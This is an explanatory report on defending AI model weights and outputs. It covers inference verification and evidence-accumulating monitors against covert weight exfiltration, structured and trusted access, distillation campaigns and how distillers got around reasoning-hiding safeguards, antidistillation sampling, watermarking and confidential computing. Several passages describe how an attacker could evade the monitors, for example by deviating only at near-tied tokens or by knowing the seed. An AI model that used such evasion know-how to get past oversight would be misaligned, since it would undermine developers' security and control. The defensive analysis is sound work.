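Once a model has calculated the probabilities for the next token, the software uses random numbers to pick a token. It generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, question and seed, the software should pick the same tokens every time, so a second machine can check its choices.

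Rinberg and colleagues, who include Keri Warr of Anthropic, designed such a check to help developers move from SL3 to SL4. They assume that an attacker fully controls the server that runs the model. The defender then does the following:

1. A gateway between the model's server and the customers records every question and answer, together with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
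2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random. The attacker must not be able to predict which ones, or they could hide the weights in the others.
3. The verification server runs a trusted copy of the model over each question and its recorded answer. Because the answer already exists, the server can process all its tokens in parallel, typically three to five times as efficiently as writing them one by one.
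4. At each position, the server uses the seed to work out which token the model should have produced. It then scores the recorded token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it.
5. It flags tokens with very low scores. If the flags pile up around one account or machine, the security team can slow the account, take the machine offline and investigate.

Checking a sample can be enough because a theft this large needs a huge number of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The check still has to recognise the hidden data, and one suspicious answer may not be enough to act on.

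Honest servers' outputs don't always match either. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The researchers sent one question to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers continued in only one way at about 95% of the points they reached. The figure was 99.8% for a Llama model that the researchers ran themselves under steadier conditions.

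An attacker who wants to avoid flags can deviate only where more than one token would pass the check. In the main experiments, this was true of about 2% of tokens. If each of these offers two acceptable choices, it can carry one bit, which gives an average of 0.02 bits per token, the lower figure in the earlier calculation. Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplification. The estimate also assumes that the recipient doesn't know the seed and that the compromised server doesn't have time to search through many possible answers. An attacker might find questions for which more than one token would pass the check unusually often.

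The defender has to trust a lot of equipment for this to work. Someone who can alter the records, choose the seeds or take over the verification server can defeat the check. The verification server also holds another copy of the weights, which a thief could target. However, it only needs to send out its verdicts, so its egress limit can be much lower than the main server's.

While building its prototype, Anthropic started cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic. A signature can reveal that someone changed an answer after the server signed it, but it can't show that the server chose the tokens the way it was supposed to. The signing has already caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates for the prototype.

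### A slowdown of 200 times, compared with what?

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and capped each reply at 500 tokens. In their main result, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left an attacker with less than 0.5% of the information that the answers could otherwise carry, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service with about a terabyte of daily traffic takes more than 200 days instead of one.

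This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit. A token that the attacker can choose freely carries about 16 bits, but an answer made of such tokens would be gibberish. The researchers also describe simpler filters that catch crude attempts, for instance by looking for long strings of numbers or text that a language model finds very improbable. Even without the method, a thief would have to accept a lower rate to get past those filters.

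The 0.5% figure, as a share of 16 bits, is 0.08 bits per token. At that rate, the service in the earlier calculation would take 1,000 days to leak the weights. Without verification, a more careful thief who hides one bit per token would need 80 days. Verification slows that thief by a factor of about 12, which is still enough to stretch a worthwhile theft to almost three years.

The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract puts it below 10⁻² (1%) while the main text gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The rate applies to each token, so about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false flag at 0.01%, and more than 99% would at 1%. Even at the lower rate, a busy service would get far too many flags to treat each one as a break-in, and the researchers left developers to decide how to combine them.

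It is also uncertain how well the results apply to frontier models. Kimi K3 has more than 90 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Many services also speed up their answers with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to approve. The researchers explain how to extend their check to this method but did not test it. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more tokens to choose from.

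### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker might leave too little evidence in any single answer to justify an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that adds up the evidence from many answers. The developer first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch at a point where one token was clearly ahead, using a period when it trusts its server. Rounding rarely causes mismatches there. The monitor then keeps a running score that starts at 1 and rises or falls after each answer.

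The method is like betting repeatedly that the server is compromised, at odds that are fair if it is honest. Suppose 20% of honest answers contain such a mismatch. The monitor might multiply the score by 2.6 whenever it finds one and by 0.6 whenever it doesn't. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If every answer contained a mismatch, the score would pass 200 after six answers.

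By Ville's inequality, an honest server's score has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use 200 as the alarm threshold and allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest rate, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%. Their actual monitor adjusts its bets while it runs and averages seven scores, each with a different definition of "clearly ahead".

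The monitor was tested on four models, using 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers for each test. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every sequence, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms on honest sequences.

An attacker who knows the seed can see where the near-ties are and deviate only there. The table gives the hidden bits per token at the three rates tested for each model, followed by the share of sequences the monitor caught within 250 answers.

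| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069: 0% | 0.0182: 46% | 0.0357: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103: 6% | 0.0258: 100% | 0.0474: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096: 0% | 0.0238: 0% | 0.0464: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068: 0% | 0.0165: 0% | 0.0304: 0% |

The monitor missed every leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B and almost every leak from OLMoE. Like Kimi K3, both models use only some of their experts for each token. Their honest answers contained more mismatches, including at points that weren't close to a tie, which makes an attacker's leaks harder to detect. The researchers acknowledge that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

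For bulk theft, these misses aren't very alarming. At 0.0464 bits per token, the example service would still take about 1,700 days to leak a terabyte. It would also send 250 answers in less than a tenth of a second, so a real monitor would have far more evidence. That should help with Llama, where the monitor caught about half the sequences at the middle rate. It may not help with the other two models, because the score tends to grow only when mismatches exceed the honest rate. Measuring the honest rate on more than the 125 answers used in the test would at least make the comparison more precise.

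A production service might be harder to monitor than the test set-up, which handled one request at a time. Rinberg and colleagues say that rounding differences most often come from changes in the number of simultaneous requests, so a busy server would probably produce more mismatches even without an attack, giving an attacker more to hide among. The 1% guarantee also depends on future questions resembling those used for calibration. If the developer changes its hardware or software, it may have to calibrate again, and it needs to be sure the server has not already been compromised when it does.

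Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier paper's rule, which labels a token dangerous if its score is very low and it ranks outside the model's top few candidates. They raised an alarm at the first dangerous token, which produced false alarms in nearly every honest sequence and never caught the attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker picked only high-ranking tokens. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed such a sensitive alarm, so the test is a bit unfair to them. But it shows that a low theoretical leak rate is of little use until someone has worked out when to raise the alarm.

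### Routes around the limit

Everything above assumes that the weights leave over the network. Someone who carries a hard drive out of the data centre avoids both the cap and the verification server. Rinberg et al. and Brown et al. both exclude physical theft from their analyses. When Anthropic built its isolated prototypes, it did not focus on giving them matching physical security. In October 2026 it added data-centre physical security to a set of goals due by July 2027, because it is now building more of its own data centres.

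Insiders who are allowed to transfer weights are harder to stop. The developer needs them to send weights to new clusters, outside hosts and backups, and it can't wait 80 days for each transfer. Every egress limit therefore needs exceptions, and someone who controls an exception could send the weights to the wrong place at full speed. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an individual developer who uses valid credentials to copy a complete model to outside cloud storage. Anthropic tries to prevent this by blocking transfers of weights to storage outside its security perimeter and requiring a second employee to approve access. These measures do more against an insider than a bandwidth cap does, though two employees working together might still get past them.

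Neither an egress limit nor inference verification hinders distillation, because customers receive the answers they train on legitimately.

Slowing the leak helps least with small secrets. A typical strong encryption key is 256 bits long. At 0.0304 hidden bits per token, the highest rate that the monitor missed completely, an attacker could send the key in about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the average length in that test. If the attacker already had an encrypted backup of the weights, the key would be all they needed. Developers therefore have to keep such keys in hardware that never releases them, because no service could work under an egress limit low enough to stop a key from leaking.

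## Giving answers without giving weights

Inference-only access lets a developer earn money from a model without sending customers its weights. A customer who has used the model every day for years still has no copy to run if the developer closes the account.

Toby Shevlane called the general idea structured access, in a 2022 chapter of that name. Most of the debate at the time was about publication, meaning which papers, code and weights AI researchers should make public. Shevlane pointed out that an AI system is also a tool, which people can use at arm's length. The developer then has to restrict what they do with it and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. That is much easier on the developer's servers than on the user's own machine. (In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of some production models by querying them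 through their public interfaces, though not a whole model.)

### What the developer can still do

Inference-only access lets a developer refuse requests, monitor use, update the model or its filters, and withdraw the model from one customer or from everyone. A developer that has released the weights has none of these controls over copies that other people run.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of each. In May 2026, one of the company's classifiers, a separate program that screens requests, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Someone running their own copy of the model could have left the classifier out.

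Because Anthropic could see the request, it also investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where the company doesn't sell access. The platform used servers in the United States to hide its location. It also used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider doesn't keep customers' text, so even in this case there was a large gap in the monitoring.

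Updates reach every customer at once. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers against distillation around the launch of its Fable 5 model, and no customer could choose to keep the old ones.

The developer can also retire a whole model. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals used Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's weaker models, because the classifiers blocked that work on the stronger ones. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher had no copy to keep running and had to move to Haiku 4.5, another weak model.

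A developer can't take back an answer it has already given, and a banned customer can return under another name. A developer's refusal also protects the public only to the extent that other available models refuse too. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator was back within days and then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

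### Who gets an account

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, for national-security reasons, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). If an account shows signs of reselling access, or of operating from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, the company can require its owner to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often exploited the programmes for these groups.

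The main weakness of an identity check is that the person who passes it may not be the person who uses the model. Grey-market resellers, which Chinese customers call transfer stations, open accounts with false identities, stolen cards or stolen login keys and sell the access. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Another served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. One of those customers, a virologist, had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour.

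Regional bans also keep out many people who only want help with homework or code. Some of them presumably buy from the resellers too, which makes the fraudulent traffic harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

Trusted access goes further by letting only approved customers use a model's most dangerous abilities. The main example is Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Claude Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two therefore differ mainly in their filters and in who can use them. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

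Anthropic argues for such programmes by citing cases its classifiers couldn't settle. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study and redesign toxins. Both described their aims as largely therapeutic, but the same work could have produced either painkillers or poisons, so a filter strict enough to stop work on poisons would also have stopped work on painkillers. The company concluded that only trusted access, with checks on the user's institution and some retained records, could make the strongest biological abilities safe to offer. This mostly shifts the problem to somebody at Anthropic, who would have to decide which governments' laboratories to trust, because the researchers in these cases were working scientists.

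By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview. The short customer list probably helps, because distilling a model takes many answers and a customer requesting that many would be easy to notice. But distillers also have less reason to target the Mythos models when Fable and Opus are openly sold. The list doesn't keep out everyone else, since contractors with a stolen key used Mythos Preview for about two weeks in April.

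### From saved answers to a new model

Distillation needs a teacher, the model that provides the answers, and a student, the model that learns from them. When the teacher is available only over a network, it works roughly like this:

1. The distiller picks a student, usually a model it has already trained on a huge amount of general text, or an open-weight one it has downloaded.
2. It gathers prompts that exercise the ability it wants. It can write them, have a model generate them, or take them from its own customers.
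3. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get.
4. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code they contain or having a model grade them.
5. It trains the student on the rest. For each token of a saved answer, the training program adjusts the student's weights slightly to make that token more likely after the tokens before it. This is supervised fine-tuning.
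6. It often continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new tasks and the training program adjusts the weights in favour of the attempts that scored well. The teacher can write the tasks or do the scoring.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, from a textbook on this kind of training, separates two meanings of the word. In the original technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. In today's looser sense, it learns from the teacher's text. The two are closely related. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃. Training on the full list minimises

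−(0.6 log *q*₁ + 0.3 log *q*₂ + 0.1 log *q*₃)

A customer sees only the token that the service picked, so the student minimises −log *q* for that token. If the service picks tokens according to those probabilities, the first comes up 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%, so the average over many answers is the same expression as when the probabilities are visible. Hiding the probabilities makes the training signal noisier, so the distiller needs more answers.

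This procedure doesn't reveal the teacher's weights, because a vast number of different settings could have produced the same saved answers. The student keeps its own architecture and learns its own weights. It may imitate the teacher closely on the kinds of prompt in the data and behave quite differently elsewhere, so distillation produces a substitute rather than a copy. The practical difference can be small for the developer, because the developer can't refuse or monitor the student's users, or withdraw the student.

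Anthropic adds that its safeguards don't carry over to a student model. Whether they do depends on which training examples the distiller chooses. A student trained on refusals will learn to refuse some requests, but a company that wants the original model's abilities would probably filter those examples out.

### What Anthropic found

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its response. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

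The companies wanted somewhat different things. MiniMax concentrated on programming by agents and using software tools. Moonshot also sought data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer through its screen. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and produce versions of politically sensitive answers that Chinese censors would allow.

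Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger numbers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, whose operators added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to have ties to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data believing that Moonshot's Kimi model would analyse it, but the data went to Anthropic, an American company.

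Some laboratories didn't need accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which resellers had recorded. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, and the reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns through network addresses, account metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same people. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is reasonable evidence that the accused companies used Claude on a large scale, although outsiders can't check it. It is weaker evidence of how much each company learned, because the exchange counts include grading, data cleaning and answers that went straight to customers, as well as training data. For example, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges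 over 17 days to Z.ai, but says that most of those in one ten-day stretch were used to clean data Z.ai already had.

Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It used the February findings to argue for tighter chip export controls. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that this might explain the timing, according to the trade site TechInformed. But other American companies describe the same problem. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek that month, and Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract the reasoning of its Gemini model.

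### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI took up the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

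The advisory is unusually specific about which firm used which model, but some of the details are odd. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, so their data could only have gone into later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could distill without fraudulent accounts.

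The advisory's most important claim is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Two days later, Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case in its own report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and said the campaigns it had traced targeted its Opus-class models. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up. Anthropic was best placed to confirm the claim about K3 and didn't, though the agencies may well have other sources.

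### Denials and silence

None of the three firms that Anthropic named in February had responded in public or answered reporters' questions when TechInformed published its article. After the September advisory, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry addressed none of the allegations about particular companies, and that no company was publicly known to have offered a rebuttal. This leaves Anthropic's account as the only detailed one, though silence isn't an admission, especially from a company facing possible sanctions.

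China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply on 27 July, after the White House accused Moonshot of exploiting Fable to build K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said that the US had no actual evidence and was applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had followed the American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them.

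The argument about speed is weak. MiniMax needed a day to switch to a new teacher, and training a student on the answers doesn't take long, as the arithmetic below shows. The charge of a double standard is stronger. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). But K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines didn't need fake accounts.

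Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that independent researchers also objected, saying they saw no evidence for the claim about K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse a standard training method with unauthorised access to data. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed it. Caixin (2026) adds that Meta released an open-weight model in August and openly described its use of distillation. All of these companies benefit from open-weight models or from selling the chips that run them, so they are no more neutral than Anthropic.

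### Sixteen million exchanges in proportion

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length. If an average exchange has 3,000 tokens, the 16 million in the February report come to 48 billion tokens. A recent large model might train on 30 trillion tokens during pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict general text. The distilled data would be 0.16% of that.

| Company | Period (2026) | Exchanges | Tokens at 3,000 each | Share of 30 trillion |
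|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek | reported in February | 16 million | 48 billion | 0.16% |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 453 billion | 1.5% |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 69 billion | 0.23% |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 36 billion | 0.12% |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 10 billion | 0.03% |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1.2 billion | 0.004% |

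The 3,000 is a guess, and long sessions with coding agents could make the real figure much higher. OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples, has about 10 billion tokens in 1.2 million examples, or about 8,300 each. At that length, the February total would be 133 billion tokens, still less than half a percent of the pretraining set.

A distiller needs a base model that already knows most of what the student will know, and the chips to train it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. For a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active weights, one pass over 48 billion tokens takes about 3×10²² operations. A single B200 chip doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take 8,300 hours, and a thousand of them would take a little over eight. Either way, the run costs about $80,000 at November's rental price. Pretraining the same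 model on 30 trillion tokens costs 625 times as much, or about $50 million. Neither figure includes failed experiments, reinforcement learning or salaries, which add a great deal.

The answers are cheap too. In July, Fable cost $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune. At that price, 48 billion tokens would cost $2.4 million even if all of them were output. The agencies say the Chinese firms saved money by sharing subscriptions bought in bulk.

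The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But ten billion tokens at Fable's price would have added only $500,000. If distillation made the figure misleading, it did so by sparing DeepSeek work that somebody else had paid for, and nobody has estimated how much that saved.

Developers shape a model's behaviour mostly after pretraining, with much smaller datasets, so a small amount of data by pretraining standards can be a large amount for this later stage. RLHF Book lists Stanford Alpaca, a well-known dataset from 2023, at about 10 million tokens, and the larger Tülu 3 at about 500 million. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be about 39 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as in OpenThoughts 3. A distiller doesn't get a base model this way, but it can get more than enough material to teach a good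 base model new skills.

### How much of the gap does it close?

In 2023, training a model on a stronger model's answers seemed to transfer very little of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the resulting models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But in tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models had barely improved on anything the training data didn't cover well, and more imitation data didn't help. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style, which fooled the raters. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

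Base models have improved enormously since then, and teacher models now write out long chains of reasoning, which show a student model both the answer and how to reach it.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. After training on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with its own R1 model, it solved 72.6%. The model learned more from a stronger model's worked answers than from its own trial and error, at a much lower cost. DeepSeek added that going beyond the existing frontier would probably still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

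Muennighoff and colleagues used far less data in *s1* (2025). They trained a similar Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples from Google's Gemini, and its score on the same 30 problems rose from 8 to 15. A thousand examples are too few for a model to learn much mathematics from, so it more likely learned to use what it had already picked up in pretraining. That fits the 2023 conclusion about base models better than it might seem to.

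In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on about 5,000 recorded sessions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing software bugs. The agent then solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. That is a high score for so few sessions, though well below the 62.3% that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a somewhat different set-up.

By 2026, developers routinely used distillation to train their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that for the smaller Qwen3 models, learning from a larger sibling took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teacher models. A teacher can correct every token of a student's attempt, while reinforcement learning may give only one score for the whole attempt.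 But correcting each token this way requires the teacher's probabilities, which a developer has for its own models and a customer with fake accounts generally doesn't. Distilling Claude would therefore probably save Alibaba less than nine tenths of the chip time.

Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese firms had collected. It also found that a model distilled from saved answers can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when those answers contain little about either, because better reasoning helps with everything. Both findings are plausible, and the second is worrying, but the company gave no figures for either.

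The closest real example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI placed six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai had another American company's best model solve hacking exercises and collected the results. Without distillation, the gap might have been a year, or it might still have been seven months. Only Z.ai could find out, by training the model again without the distilled data.

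Distillation seems to be very good at bringing out skills that a strong base model nearly has, but poor at supplying knowledge it lacks. It can save a competent follower months of work and a lot of money. The agencies' claim that it is the core of six companies' strategies goes further than the published evidence. Moonshot still had to design and pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and fake accounts could not have replaced that work.

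### Catching distillers

A single prompt from someone distilling a model can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

The number of requests an account sends is a poor guide to whether it belongs to a campaign. In February, 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account for the whole campaign. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and had a network of 5,380 accounts for sending them. If it used them all equally, each sent fewer than six requests a day, which is fewer than many people send in a morning. The company therefore has to link accounts through shared payment methods, timing and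 network addresses, and it tries to trace a whole network to its owner before acting.

Detection probably raised Alibaba's costs but didn't stop it. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, and Alibaba moved to a second pool. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Detection can do even less about SenseTime's method, in which a reseller records customers' conversations, because those customers may be completely honest.

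The burden on honest users depends on the false alarm rate, which Anthropic hasn't published. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 22,500 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so about four fifths of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Asking those customers to verify their identity would be tolerable, but banning them automatically would be unacceptable.

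Safeguards built for other purposes can also hinder distillation. Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking ability, but the model's cybersecurity filters spoiled the results. Z.ai's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. This is the best evidence so far of a defence making a distiller abandon a target. The same filters also block honest security researchers, who have to apply for access to Mythos.

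### Hiding the reasoning

Developers try not to show customers a model's step-by-step reasoning because it is good training data. Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning, and the service gives the customer an encrypted reference to the original so that a later request can continue from it.

Distillers have tried to get around this. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the few that worked were enough to start a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found that they could carry the encrypted reference into a new conversation and have Claude turn it back into readable reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a similar problem at OpenAI, where the security firm Xint found a flaw in how the service condenses long conversations that let researchers move reasoning from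 one model to another.

Anthropic responded with a feature called preserved thinking, introduced with Fable 5.1. It stops new API accounts from editing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. This also prevents honest programmers from making legitimate edits, such as correcting a mistake or removing material that is no longer relevant. Everyone loses the ability to read the full reasoning and see where an answer went wrong.

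Anthropic says that summarizing a model's reasoning makes stolen transcripts less useful, but it hasn't published a measurement of how much less. The protection is probably weakest for agents. A coding agent has to deliver its code and commands to be useful, and a student model can learn from those without the reasoning behind them.

### Spoiling the answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) demonstrates one method, which shifts the teacher model's choice of tokens towards reasoning that harms a student model trained on it. Students learned much less from the altered answers than from ordinary answers of comparable accuracy, but strengthening the effect also made the teacher less accurate.

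This is the hardest of the defences to justify to honest customers. With the false-alarm rate assumed above, four out of five people receiving the altered answers would be paying customers who had done nothing wrong. Someone who fails an identity check can complain, but a hospital or an engineering firm that receives slightly worse advice has no reason to suspect anything. Distillers, by contrast, have sophisticated systems for testing the quality of the answers they receive and detecting countermeasures, according to the agencies' own advisory.

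### Marking the answers

A developer can also leave a hidden fingerprint in its model's answers and look for it later in a suspected student model. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the service slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the bias, but someone with the key can check for it by counting how many tokens come from the favoured half.

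Ordinary text would have about 50%. If a student has picked up a faint trace of the habit and produces 51%, the excess over *n* tokens is 0.02√*n* standard deviations, treating the tokens as independent. That is 0.6 after 1,000 tokens, which could easily be chance, but 6 after 90,000, which almost never would be. Generating 90,000 tokens costs a few dollars at most, so a tester who can query the student freely can detect even a weak trace.

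Sander and colleagues tested the idea in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). When they had the student's weights, they could detect training on marked answers with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text was marked. Several of the accused Chinese firms publish their weights, so their models would be easy to test.

Fingerprints barely affect honest users, though they may make the wording of answers slightly less natural. They don't prevent distillation, because the student already exists by the time anyone can test it. They are useful as evidence, which critics of the claim about Kimi K3 said was missing. A distiller can weaken the fingerprint by having another model rewrite the answers, and Z.ai and Xiaomi already clean up or rewrite much of their data for other reasons. A fingerprint in a student's text also can't show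 who collected the answers or whether they broke any contract to do it.

All four defences depend on the distiller needing this particular teacher. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to teach others without access to Claude or GPT, and that they may be easier to learn from. The OpenThoughts 3 experiments provide some support for this, as QwQ-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, was a better teacher than the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can use its full probabilities and its complete reasoning, and no company will see the requests.

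## Tying a model to approved hardware

A developer that sells access to a model's outputs but not its weights still has to load the weights onto servers, which often belong to another company. Hardware can protect the developer's interests there in two ways. The developer can encrypt the model so that only approved chips can decrypt it, though those chips can still run other models or software. Or a chip maker can build chips that stop working without a valid permit, whatever model their owner wants to run. Encrypted models are already a commercial product, while chips that need permits are still mostly a proposal.

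Companies routinely encrypt files on disk or in transit, but this doesn't protect a model while it runs, because the computation needs the unencrypted weights. Computing directly on encrypted data is possible in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) dismisses it as too immature for frontier-sized models. The decrypted weights therefore have to be in a machine's memory, which the machine's administrator can normally read.

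Confidential computing is meant to stop a machine's administrator from reading the model's weights. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and blocks everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from accessing its memory. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which chip and software are running, so that a remote user can check the machine before trusting it with a secret.

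### From encrypted file to working model

Pattern Labs, a security company that has since become Irregular, worked out with Anthropic how to use these features to protect weights. Their design has seven main steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. The encrypted file can then go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. The developer and the host agree on a small program that will load and run the model. The program contains no secrets, so both can inspect it. They record its measurement, a short number calculated from the program that changes if anyone alters it.
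3. The host starts the program in a protected area. The hardware measures what it has loaded, and the program creates a temporary pair of keys: a public key that locks messages and a private key that opens them. The private key never leaves the protected area.
4. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and the public key. Its signing key has certificates that lead back to the manufacturer.
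5. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved programs. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
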